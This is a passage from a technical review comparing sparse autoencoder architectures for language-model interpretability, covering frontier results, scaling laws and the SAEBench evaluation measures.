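| BatchTopK: Bussmann and colleagues | TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK | GPT-2 small, layer 8; Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 3,072 to 24,576; 16,384 on Gemma | 16, 32 and 64 | 1 billion |

None of the four papers gives error bars over repeated training runs for its frontier curves.

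### Gated against ReLU

Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents to make up for the extra compute that Gated SAEs need in training. (An appendix to their paper has the two widths the wrong way round.) On the one-layer model, the Gated SAEs scored higher on loss recovered at every L0.

On the two larger models, they trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of each layer's attention, which moves information between tokens, and MLP, which processes each token separately. They report that at many of these sites a Gated SAE needs half the L0 for the same loss recovered.

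In their individual runs on the MLP output of layer 16 in Pythia-2.8B, a ReLU SAE recovered 78.4% of the loss with 79.8 active latents per token, and a Gated SAE recovered the same share with 38.3. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, both types recovered about 97.1%, the ReLU SAE with 27.8 active latents and the Gated SAE with 12.3. When both had about 28 active latents, the ReLU SAE raised the model's loss by 0.49 and the Gated SAE by 0.25.

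At sites where most latents of both types were alive, the ratio of L0s was usually between 1.5 and 2.5 on Pythia-2.8B and between 2 and 3.5 on Gemma-7B. The gain did not shrink on the larger model. It may have grown, but the two models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size.

Some of the larger gaps on Gemma-7B are probably due more to dead latents than to the activation rule. At layer 6 of the residual stream, a ReLU SAE needed 25.4 active latents to recover 97.9%, while a Gated SAE recovered 97.8% with 4.3. But only 39% of the ReLU SAE's latents were alive, compared with 98% of the Gated SAE's. At layer 27, one ReLU SAE had 1.7% of its latents alive and recovered 47%, while a Gated SAE with a similar L0 had 32% alive and recovered 85%.

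The lists also include a few runs with identical settings, which give a rough idea of the noise. Three such Gated SAEs at layer 20 recovered between 98.53% and 98.62%, with L0s from 28.0 to 29.3. The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 27.8 recovered 97.15%, so the gap between the architectures was about 15 times the spread among the Gated runs. ReLU runs may vary more, since two with the same settings on that layer's MLP output recovered 84.2% and 85.6%, with 53% and 66% of their latents alive.

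Loss recovered was misleading at one site, the attention output of layer 27. A ReLU SAE there had an L0 that rounds to zero and a loss recovered of 121%, higher than any Gated SAE at that site. The SAEs were trained and tested on text that differed from Gemma's own training data, and on this text the model predicted better when that layer's attention output was replaced by its average. The ReLU SAE's higher score therefore doesn't measure how well it describes the model.

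### What the human raters found

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also asked people to judge whether latents were interpretable, without telling them which architecture each latent came from. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. The raters answered "no", "maybe" or "yes", which counted as 0, 1 and 2.

Gated latents scored 0.13 higher than ReLU latents on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The interval for each model alone included zero, ranging from −0.07 to 0.33 on Pythia-2.8B and from −0.04 to 0.29 on Gemma-7B. The paper concludes that Gated latents are at least comparable to ReLU latents.

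The results behind this average differed by site. On MLP outputs, the Gated latents scored 0.40 higher, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.63. On the residual stream, which the TopK and BatchTopK papers used for all their comparisons, they scored 0.07 lower, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.12. A large gain on the frontier came with no detectable gain in interpretability on the residual stream, although a study this small could have missed a modest one.

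### How much of the gap comes from the encoder

To compare the learned directions alone, Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders and used a slower search algorithm to choose the latents and their strengths for each activation. The best Gated dictionary was still ahead, but only slightly. The best ReLU dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 100, even when the search could use only 30 latents.

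This suggests that a ReLU SAE trained with a weak penalty can learn a good dictionary, but that its encoder activates too many latents. The paper acknowledges that removing the weakest activations after training, which takes little compute, might close some of the gap. Gao and colleagues similarly found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and then applying a TopK limit or a threshold sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty. ReLU therefore ranks low partly because both papers ran it without a threshold in their main comparisons.

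### TopK on GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues compared ReLU, Gated, TopK and ProLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. ProLU has a threshold like JumpReLU's but uses a different method to train it. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower reconstruction error at a given L0 than ReLU and ProLU, and was comparable to Gated. With 131,072 latents, inserting the TopK SAE raised the model's loss less than inserting any of the other three.

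This comparison was fair to the older architectures. Gao and colleagues tried several learning rates and penalties for each and trained them for many more tokens than the other papers did. These SAEs had about as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs, or fewer, so dead latents cannot explain why ReLU did worse here.

They also varied the dictionary size with L0 fixed at 128. As the dictionary grew, TopK's error fell faster than ReLU's, so TopK's lead increased. This is the most direct evidence in the four papers about whether ReLU's relative performance changes in a larger dictionary, but it comes from one layer of a small model.

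The published comparison of architectures is much narrower on GPT-4 than on GPT-2 small. At an L0 of 128, TopK damaged GPT-4's predictions less than the other architectures did at the same reconstruction error. The same was true on GPT-2 small, but the researchers say they are less confident about the GPT-4 runs. The GPT-4 result also relates reconstruction error to prediction damage at only one L0, and a full frontier would need a range of L0s.

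### The scaling laws

The GPT-4 part of the paper is mainly about how TopK SAEs improve with size. Gao and colleagues first looked at the lowest error for a given amount of compute, following Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024). They considered this a questionable goal because an SAE's latents are what matter, and errors at different widths are not fairly comparable. They also trained SAEs until the error stopped falling.

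The number of training tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, where *n* is the number of latents. Doubling the dictionary therefore required about 50% to 60% more tokens. Larger dictionaries used fewer tokens per latent, and Gao and colleagues expect the trend to break at some point.

For converged SAEs on GPT-4, they fitted the normalised reconstruction error with this formula:

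$$L(n,k) = \exp\big(\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n\big) + \exp\big(\zeta + \eta \log k\big)$$

The fitted values are α = −0.50, $\beta_k$ = 0.26, $\beta_n$ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second depends only on *k*, so it is a floor that extra latents cannot lower.

With *k* = 32, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.36 for about a million, and the floor accounts for 0.20 of each. Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the rest by about 11%. With *k* = 128, each doubling cuts it by about 14%, and the floor is slightly lower, at 0.18. A larger dictionary therefore helps more when more latents can be active, at least while *k* is small compared with the dimension of the activations.

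The floor surprised Gao and colleagues, since a large enough SAE could in principle reconstruct anything. They suggest that part of each activation has little structure for an SAE to learn. In a test on 768-dimensional random noise, the error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ on GPT-2 small's activations, which are also 768-dimensional. If part of each activation behaves like this noise, its error would fall so slowly that it would look much like a floor.

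They also trained SAEs on a series of models of different sizes with GPT-4's architecture, holding *k* at 32. The larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. The scaling exponent was also worse, so each doubling of the dictionary reduced error less on a larger model.

These laws describe TopK SAEs. Predicting how architectures would rank at 16 million latents would require similar fits for the others, which the paper does not include for GPT-4. Even the 16-million-latent TopK SAE is an imperfect test of the formula, because the researchers lacked the compute to train it to convergence.

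### Four measures beyond reconstruction

Gao and colleagues scored their SAEs in four other ways because they did not regard the frontier as the goal. All four scores generally improved with more latents, but the effect of *k* depended on the measure.

**Downstream loss** is the rise in the language model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. With L0 fixed, it followed a power law in reconstruction error as the dictionary grew. TopK beat the older architectures by more on this measure than on reconstruction error.

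**Probe loss** tests whether an SAE has latents for concepts people already know. The researchers collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks covering topics such as sentiment, language and occupation. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to each latent separately and kept the best result. As *k* rose, the scores improved and then got worse. TopK generally did better than ReLU on GPT-2 small. The researchers say the measure is quite noisy and relies on knowing which features a model should have.

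**Explainability** tests whether a simple rule predicts when a latent fires. The test used Neuron to Graph, which starts from text that activates a latent, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which tokens in that ending can be replaced by any other token. The patterns predicted activations best in SAEs with many latents and a small *k*. At the same width and similar L0, patterns for TopK latents caught over 1.5 times as large a share of the actual activations as patterns for ReLU latents. Their precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, was slightly lower, at over 0.9 times ReLU's.

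Measuring both matters because a broad explanation can look better than it is. One latent in earlier work fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicted it would fire on every "stop" still scored high, because the score depended mostly on catching the cases where the latent did fire. This problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

**Ablation sparsity** measures how many of the model's output predictions change when one latent is switched off. The researchers took the vector of changes over all possible next tokens at several positions and computed $(L_1/L_2)^2$, which equals *m* if *m* entries change equally and the rest don't change. They then divided by the vector's length to get a fraction. On GPT-2 small, this fraction was 10% to 14% when a latent was switched off and about 60% when one coordinate of the residual stream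 was switched off. The effects became more concentrated as *k* increased, up to a point.

The trends for probe loss and ablation sparsity both reversed near *k* = 512. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so with 512 active latents an SAE can reconstruct well using latents that fire on a large share of tokens. Those latents were noticeably less interpretable.

The best *k* depends on what the SAE is for. A small *k* is better for simple explanations, while a moderately large one is better for probes and ablations. The researchers compared only TopK and ReLU on probe loss and explainability, and only on GPT-2 small. They published no comparison of architectures on ablation sparsity.

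### JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B

In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs, but not ReLU ones, on a larger open model, Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of three layers. At a given L0, JumpReLU raised the model's loss less than Gated did, and did as well as TopK or slightly better. They call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods.

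One of the two Gated versions used the original loss, and about 40% of its latents died at layer 20, so some plots for that layer omit it. The other version used a modified penalty that avoided this problem. It also performed worse than JumpReLU, so dead latents probably don't explain Gated's lower ranking here.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 80 latents, but they fire so often that they can be a noticeable share of the latents active on a token when L0 is 50 or 100. The paper suggests that Gated SAEs may be close to the best frontier possible without such latents. If so, JumpReLU would lose much of its lead over Gated if they were removed.

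Five raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs and found the three architectures similarly interpretable. In an automated test, a language model, Gemini Flash, wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. Its predictions were a little better on average for JumpReLU than for Gated, but this difference was much smaller than the variation among latents of the same architecture. The test also pooled SAEs with very different L0s. An untrained JumpReLU SAE with random directions scored much lower than the trained ones but clearly above zero.

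Such scores now look like weaker evidence. In a 2026 study cited by Shi and colleagues, SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations.

All the published results in the JumpReLU paper come from one model, which the researchers list as a limitation. They mention that preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results, but they did not publish the numbers.

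### BatchTopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues returned to layer 8 of GPT-2 small. With 32 active latents per token, BatchTopK mostly beat TopK on both reconstruction error and the rise in the model's loss across four dictionary sizes from 3,072 to 24,576. They compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU at only one of these sizes, 12,288, because JumpReLU's penalty has to be tuned to match L0. At that size, BatchTopK did better on both measures at L0s of about 16, 32 and 64.

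On Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents, BatchTopK again beat TopK and had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every L0. But it beat JumpReLU on the model's loss only at an L0 of 16, and JumpReLU did better at 32 and 64.

The ranking of these two architectures changed between models, and on Gemma it also depended on the measure. Model size may not be the cause, since the dictionary had 16 latents per residual stream dimension on GPT-2 small and about 7 on Gemma 2 2B. The layers and the models' training also differed. Each setting was run only once, so noise could also explain some of the change.

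### Disagreements over first place

Gao and colleagues ranked TopK first overall. In the JumpReLU paper, JumpReLU matched or beat TopK. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK outperformed both on GPT-2 small, but got mixed results on Gemma 2 2B. In each comparison, the researchers' own architecture ranked at or near the top.

Training settings could produce this pattern without anyone intending it. Bussmann and colleagues trained every SAE, including JumpReLU, with a learning rate of 0.0003. The JumpReLU paper used 0.00007 and eight times as many tokens. A short training run may hurt JumpReLU more than BatchTopK, because JumpReLU has to learn thresholds. ProLU and JumpReLU show how much training can matter. Their activation functions have the same form, but ProLU lost to TopK in one paper, while JumpReLU matched or beat TopK in another.

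The gaps between the best-performing architectures are also small. ReLU SAEs often needed about twice as many active latents as Gated SAEs to reach the same loss recovered. But the JumpReLU and BatchTopK papers show their results as curves, and describe the differences from TopK or JumpReLU with words such as "slightly" and "comparable". Without repeated runs, there is no way to tell whether the smallest differences would persist if the SAEs were retrained.

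An early test on a practical task ranked SAE types in the same order as other comparisons. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The researchers edited SAE latents to change the model's answer. Gated SAEs did better than ReLU SAEs throughout, and TopK SAEs did better than Gated SAEs in most cases. Success correlated with both sparsity and loss recovered, but more strongly with sparsity. The test covered only one narrow task, and the SAEs had been trained on examples of it.

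### The missing comparisons

ReLU came last on the frontier wherever these papers gave a usable comparison. But only two of the four included it, and neither of those tested JumpReLU or BatchTopK. ReLU's place below those two is inferred from separate comparisons: JumpReLU beat Gated on Gemma 2 9B, and Gated beat ReLU on Gemma-7B and other models. The inference is probably sound because the gap between ReLU and Gated is large. The same reasoning would be much less reliable for architectures whose results differ only slightly.

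The four papers compared seven of the ten possible pairs among ReLU, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK. The missing pairs are ReLU with JumpReLU, ReLU with BatchTopK, and Gated with BatchTopK. No paper tested all five architectures on the same model, even at one dictionary size.

No paper varied both dictionary size and the language model in a full grid. The Gated paper covered three models but mostly used one pair of widths. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU at several widths, but on one small model. The comparison between TopK and BatchTopK came closest to a grid, with four widths on GPT-2 small and one on Gemma 2 2B. Its largest dictionary had 24,576 latents, less than a fifth as many as the JumpReLU paper used and about 1/680 as many as the largest TopK SAE on GPT-4.

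## SAEBench: seven architectures on eight measures

The four papers from 2024 left three pairs of architectures uncompared and used different training setups. SAEBench (Karvonen et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) compares all the pairs using one training setup. It scores each SAE on eight measures, only one of which concerns reconstruction.

### One training recipe

The seven architectures are ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-anneal. P-anneal is a ReLU SAE whose penalty is a sum of $f_i^p$ over the latents, with *p* falling gradually from 1 (the usual L1 penalty) toward 0 during training. At *p* = 0.2, a latent of strength 100 adds only 2.5 times as much to the penalty as a latent of strength 1, so the penalty is closer to a count of active latents and causes less shrinkage. The Matryoshka SAEs use the BatchTopK rule, so any difference between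 Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs comes from the nested loss.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each architecture with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They aimed for L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. This gives 252 combinations, and the paper reports over 200 SAEs. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, in the same order and with the same learning rate. The TopK variants matched the target L0s by design, while the other architectures matched them only approximately because their penalties control L0 indirectly.

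A shared recipe removes many of the differences that complicated earlier comparisons, but it may not suit every architecture equally well. SAEBench uses the learning rate from the BatchTopK paper, while the JumpReLU paper used a much lower one and 16 times as many tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU SAEs at several points in training, many scores had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens. That is some evidence that 500 million is enough for those two architectures, but they didn't run the same check on JumpReLU. They also trained only one SAE per combination, so the results don't show how much retraining the same SAE would change its scores.

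One result did change with the training recipe. In a test version of the benchmark, released in December 2024, ReLU SAEs showed less feature absorption than the newer architectures. For the final version, the researchers switched to a more recent ReLU recipe from Anthropic, and ReLU SAEs then showed the most absorption of any architecture. In a web post on the update, Karvonen and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a high share of dead latents.

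### Loss recovered and automated interpretability

The measures have very different scales. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran most of them on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, and those scores serve as a reference point below.

Loss recovered is the measure described earlier, with zeroed activations as the baseline. Karvonen and colleagues compute it on 3,200 passages of 128 tokens each.

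Automated interpretability tests whether a short description of a latent predicts when the latent activates. GPT-4o mini reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description. It then gets 14 new passages in random order and uses the description to predict which ones activate the latent. Two are among the passages that activate the latent most strongly, two come from a sample weighted toward strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

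If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 of 14 right, or 71%. Chanin's reference SAE scored 84%, only about 13 percentage points above that baseline.

### Sparse probing and absorption

Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can detect a human-labelled concept. One task is to pick out nurses' biographies from those of people in several professions. Karvonen and colleagues average each latent's activation over a biography and pick the latent whose average differs most between nurses and everyone else. They fit a simple classifier to that latent's average on 4,000 examples and test it on 1,000 others. The score is the average accuracy over 35 such yes-or-no tasks, which also cover languages, programming languages, news topics, and the product category and sentiment of reviews. Chanin's reference SAE scored 72% with one latent, compared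 with about 65% for a single coordinate of the residual stream.

The absorption measure builds on the first-letter test from *A is for Absorption*. For each letter, Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on the model's activations, which gives them a direction for, say, "starts with S". They then use sparse probing to find the SAE's main latent for that letter. Another latent also counts as a main latent if adding it clearly improves detection, so an SAE isn't penalised for having separate latents for upper-case and lower-case S.

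For each word, the researchers add up how much the main latents contribute in the "starts with S" direction (*M*) and how much other latents contribute (*A*). The absorption score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

If the main latent contributed 1 on the word "short" and a latent specific to "short" contributed 3, the score would be 0.75. The score is 0 if the main latents supply as much of the direction as the activation contains. Under the benchmark's settings, every other latent that contributes positively counts, however slight its contribution, so some of the score may come from incidental overlap. The charts show 1 minus the average score, so higher is better.

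### RAVEL and unlearning

RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing other facts about it. For example, the researchers try to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan where people still speak French. They run the SAE on the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", replace some of the latent values for Paris with those for Tokyo, and put the decoded result back into the model. A mask trained on 7,000 examples selects which latents to replace.

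The cause score is how often the target fact changes as intended, and the isolation score is how often the other facts stay the same. RAVEL's final score is the average of the two. Chanin's reference SAE scored 0.68 for cause and 0.74 for isolation, for an average of 0.71. A supervised method that learns its own directions from labelled examples reached 0.87. The benchmark uses cities and Nobel Prize winners, with three attributes each.

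The unlearning measure tests whether an SAE can help remove dangerous biology knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues look for latents that fire often on biology text and rarely on Wikipedia text, and force them to negative values whenever they fire. They try 16 combinations of settings and keep those that leave the model with over 99% accuracy on unrelated questions. The SAE's score is based on the remaining combination that gives the lowest accuracy on the dangerous biology questions. Both tests use only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in every order of the answer options.

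### SCR and TPP

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, the researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. They then try to remove the gender signal by setting 20 latents to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

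To choose the 20 latents, they train a second classifier to predict gender. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, give the formula for each latent's contribution to such a classifier:

$$(d_a \cdot P)(\bar a_{pos} - \bar a_{neg})$$

Here $d_a$ is the latent's direction, *P* is the classifier's weight vector, and the second bracket is the difference in the latent's average activation between the two groups. A latent ranks high if it fires more for one gender and also pushes the classifier toward an answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

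$$S_{SCR} = \frac{A_{ablated} - A_{biased}}{A_{oracle} - A_{biased}}$$

$A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If deleting the latents raises accuracy from 65% to 80%, and the unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 15/30, or 0.5. Chanin's reference SAE scored 0.26.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. One test uses biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, with one classifier for each profession. The researchers delete the 20 latents that contribute most to the "dentist" classifier, measure how much accuracy each of the five classifiers loses, and repeat this for the other professions. The score is the average loss for the targeted classifier minus the average loss for the others. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make good SAEs score negative.)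 If the dentist classifier lost 8 percentage points and the others lost 1 each, the result would be 0.07. The reference SAE scored 0.045.

Deleting latents is a demanding test because a concept may be spread over many of them. If 100 latents carry information about gender, deleting 20 can leave most of that information. In RAVEL, by contrast, a few strong edits may be enough to change the model's answer.

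For SCR and TPP, SAEBench adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back after the deletion, so that only the deleted latents affect the result. An SAE with weaker reconstruction therefore isn't directly penalised. For RAVEL, SAEBench leaves the error out because including it often lowered the scores by about 0.02.

### The order on the frontier

With 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 below 100, the order on the sparsity–fidelity frontier, from best to worst, was:

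1. BatchTopK
2. TopK
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka
6. P-anneal
7. ReLU

SAEBench's ranking confirms that ReLU falls below JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which could only be inferred from the 2024 papers. It also agrees with the BatchTopK paper on the order of BatchTopK and TopK, and with the JumpReLU paper on the order of JumpReLU and Gated. But JumpReLU ranks below TopK in SAEBench, whereas it matched or slightly beat TopK in the JumpReLU paper, which used a larger model and much longer training.

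Between L0s of 100 and 500, most of these differences nearly disappear, and only p-anneal and ReLU remain clearly behind. At an L0 of 200, for example, the frontier gives little reason to choose one of the other five architectures over another.

### How the order changes by measure

The other measures produce different orders, though the paper presents most of them as charts and describes only some of the positions in words.

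| Measure | Best | Other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka fifth, ReLU last |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | P-anneal ahead of Gated, ReLU last |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU last |
| SCR | Matryoshka | ReLU last |
| TPP | Matryoshka | ReLU last |
| One-latent probing, L0 of 40 to 200 | Matryoshka, or close to it | Scores close together |
| One-latent probing, all L0s | ReLU, at an L0 above 200 | Scores close together |
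| Automated interpretability | Matryoshka and BatchTopK about level | Many others behind |
| Unlearning | No clear leader | ReLU comparable to the others |

Matryoshka leads on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0, although it ranks fifth on the frontier. Karvonen and colleagues report a margin of 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. Matryoshka often loses its lead at L0s above 200. The lead is clearest in the largest dictionaries, and Matryoshka does not lead on SCR with Pythia-160M.

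Seven architectures make 21 pairs, and moving Matryoshka from fifth to first reverses four of them. Even if nothing else changed, the rank correlation τ between the frontier order and the order on SCR, RAVEL or TPP would be 0.62. On absorption, p-anneal also overtakes Gated, which reverses a fifth pair and lowers τ to at most 0.52. These correlations are moderately high, but someone choosing an architecture from the frontier would miss the best one on all four measures.

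Matryoshka isn't the only architecture whose ranking depends on the measure. P-anneal consistently does better than Gated on absorption, while Gated does better on loss recovered. Neither is better in general, and the choice between them depends on whether a user cares more about reliable general latents or about preserving the model's predictions.

ReLU ranks last on five measures, but its 65,000-latent SAEs with an L0 above 200 have the best one-latent probing scores. This fits the Gated paper's finding that ReLU SAEs with a weak penalty can learn good directions. The probing scores are close together, though, and an SAE with several hundred active latents per token is hard to inspect.

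### How much the five wins are worth

Matryoshka's five wins amount to fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. The method was designed to reduce absorption, so its win there shows that it works as intended but is weaker evidence of its general usefulness. SCR and TPP choose and delete latents in the same way, and Chanin later found both unreliable at their standard settings. On sparse probing, Matryoshka is "near best" in the web post but a win in the conference paper. That leaves RAVEL as the clearest win, since the measure is neither closely tied to Matryoshka's purpose nor in dispute.

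Some SAEBench authors also worked on the architectures it tests. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda are authors of both the SAEBench and Matryoshka papers. But p-anneal, which came from a team that included Karvonen and two other SAEBench authors, ranked sixth on the frontier, so the benchmark has not simply favoured its authors' own designs.

Karvonen and colleagues say in their web post that the other architectures (TopK, BatchTopK, p-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU) were often difficult to tell apart on the benchmark's measures. Most of these designs were meant to improve reconstruction, but their gains on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier did not lead to clear gains on the other measures.

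On a different interpretability test, yet another architecture, P-anneal, did best. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) had a language model describe a latent and then rank three passages by how strongly they activate it. Guessing would produce the right order one time in six. They divided each SAE's latents into four groups by their average share of the total activation. P-anneal had the highest accuracy in every group, from 67% to 72%, and no other architecture reached 70% in any group.

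That is weak evidence for p-anneal, because the architectures were not compared under the same conditions. Zhang and Wang pooled over 600 SAEs from several sources, including 162 that they trained themselves on 74 million tokens each. Those 162 covered six architectures but not p-anneal, so the averages for the other architectures include many briefly trained SAEs on small models, and p-anneal's does not.

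### The effect of L0

The best L0 also depends on the measure. Sparser SAEs often do better on automated interpretability. Loss recovered, RAVEL, TPP and absorption improve as L0 rises, and RAVEL and TPP are best at values above 400, well outside the range researchers normally use. SCR and sparse probing tend to peak at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in each active latent, which would make the concepts harder to separate. They were surprised that SCR does not follow the same pattern as TPP, since the two tests are so similar.

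SAEBench suggests an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise. It also advises anyone testing a new architecture to train SAEs at several L0s between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines. If only one SAE of each type is tested, a higher RAVEL score might only mean that the higher-scoring SAE had more active latents.

### Why better reconstruction can mean worse latents

To show how the frontier can mislead, Karvonen and colleagues consider an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active latent per token. No other SAE could beat it on the frontier, as Gao and colleagues also noted.

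It would do badly on most of the other tests:

- **Sparse probing:** each latent fires on one exact activation, which would hardly ever recur in another biography. No single latent could pick out nurses.
- **RAVEL:** one latent would hold everything about Paris in a given sentence. Replacing it with Tokyo's would change the country, but also the language and the continent.
- **SCR:** information about gender would be spread over a huge number of latents, each of which also carried information about the profession. Deleting 20 of them would achieve almost nothing.

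A dictionary of 65,000 latents is far from this extreme, but absorption similarly improves an SAE's score on the frontier while making its general latents less reliable.

The comparison of BatchTopK and Matryoshka gives an idea of the size of the effect. In the Matryoshka paper, Bussmann and colleagues used the benchmark's own baseline SAEs and trained their Matryoshka SAEs on the same data in the same order. These are the results with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 of 40:

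| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption score (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

BatchTopK scored two percentage points higher than Matryoshka on reconstruction but had about ten times as much absorption. At higher L0s, the two damaged the language model's predictions about equally. Matryoshka took about 50% longer to train.

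Reconstruction still matters, because an SAE that leaves out much of an activation may be missing the feature a researcher is looking for. But small differences on the frontier can come from either better latents or more absorption, and the frontier doesn't show which.

### The limits of the benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues note that sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range, so they barely separate the architectures, dictionary sizes and L0s. Gao and colleagues' probe scores were noisy. A one-latent probing score can show that an SAE is better than raw coordinates of the residual stream, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two modern SAEs.

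The tests that rely on labelled data also cover very few concepts. The benchmark has labels for professions, product categories, languages, first letters and a few other things, so most of an SAE's tens of thousands of latents play no part in these scores. An architecture could separate gender from profession very well but represent legal reasoning poorly, for example, and the benchmark would not show it. The unlearning test covers even less, because Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing test sets for the measure to make sense.

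The researchers also tested the measures by training TopK SAEs on the fully trained Pythia-1B and on a version with random weights, where the SAEs should be bad. The SAEs from the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, and slightly better on automated interpretability, but those from the random model scored higher on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the TPP result, because classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy and TPP was meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. Even so, a high TPP score is not enough to show that an SAE has found anything meaningful.

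SAEBench does not combine the eight measures into one score because their scales differ, some are much noisier than others, and any set of weights would be arbitrary. Either BatchTopK or Matryoshka could have the highest average, depending on the weight given to loss recovered. SAEBench recommends choosing an SAE by the measures closest to its intended use.

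## What changes when the dictionary grows

A larger dictionary can change the size of the gap between two architectures, or it can reverse their order. Only a reversal makes a test on a small dictionary wrong about which architecture is better at the larger size. SAEBench has the broadest evidence on this, because Karvonen and colleagues trained all seven architectures with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

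### Scores that rise and scores that fall

For each architecture and size, Karvonen and colleagues averaged the scores of the SAEs with L0s between 40 and 200. On Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally rose with dictionary size for every architecture. Absorption got worse for every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka. With the number of deleted latents held constant, SCR fell for most architectures but generally rose for Matryoshka.

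The architectures differed in similar ways at the smaller sizes, but less clearly. Matryoshka's advantage on absorption and SCR therefore widens as the dictionary grows, though a test with 16,000 latents would already have favoured it. Its disadvantage in preserving the model's predictions shrinks as the dictionary grows. Bussmann and colleagues report that the difference in the model's loss between Matryoshka and BatchTopK disappears with larger dictionaries, higher L0s and longer training.

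Bussmann and colleagues also found that the gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs widens as the dictionary grows, using a method that needs no labelled concepts. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the latents' directions. It had a quarter as many latents as the original and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. If it rebuilds the directions well, the original latents share much of their content, as "red triangle" and "red square" would. At 36,864 latents, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's directions and 42% in Matryoshka's. BatchTopK's figure rose with dictionary size, while Matryoshka's stayed roughly constant.

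### Splitting and the deletion budget

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that feature splitting causes the falling scores. Consistent with this, Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts the smaller SAE already had, but more sparsely.

A simpler explanation for the lower SCR scores of larger dictionaries is that the test deletes 20 latents regardless of dictionary size. That is 0.5% of a 4,096-latent dictionary but only 0.03% of a 65,536-latent one. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents at six budgets, from 5 deletions to 500. Most architectures still scored lower at the larger size.

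The check doesn't fully settle the matter because each comparison deleted the same number of latents at both sizes, so the deleted share was always four times smaller in the larger dictionary. A more direct test would delete 20 latents from the smaller SAE and 80 from the larger one. Deleting 500 latents should cover most of a concept in either SAE, but Chanin found that SCR at this budget falls as an SAE trains, which makes the result hard to interpret.

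The two explanations also overlap. If a concept takes up more latents in a wide dictionary, deleting 20 latents removes less of the concept. This also makes inspecting latents by hand harder, because there are more of them to find for each concept.

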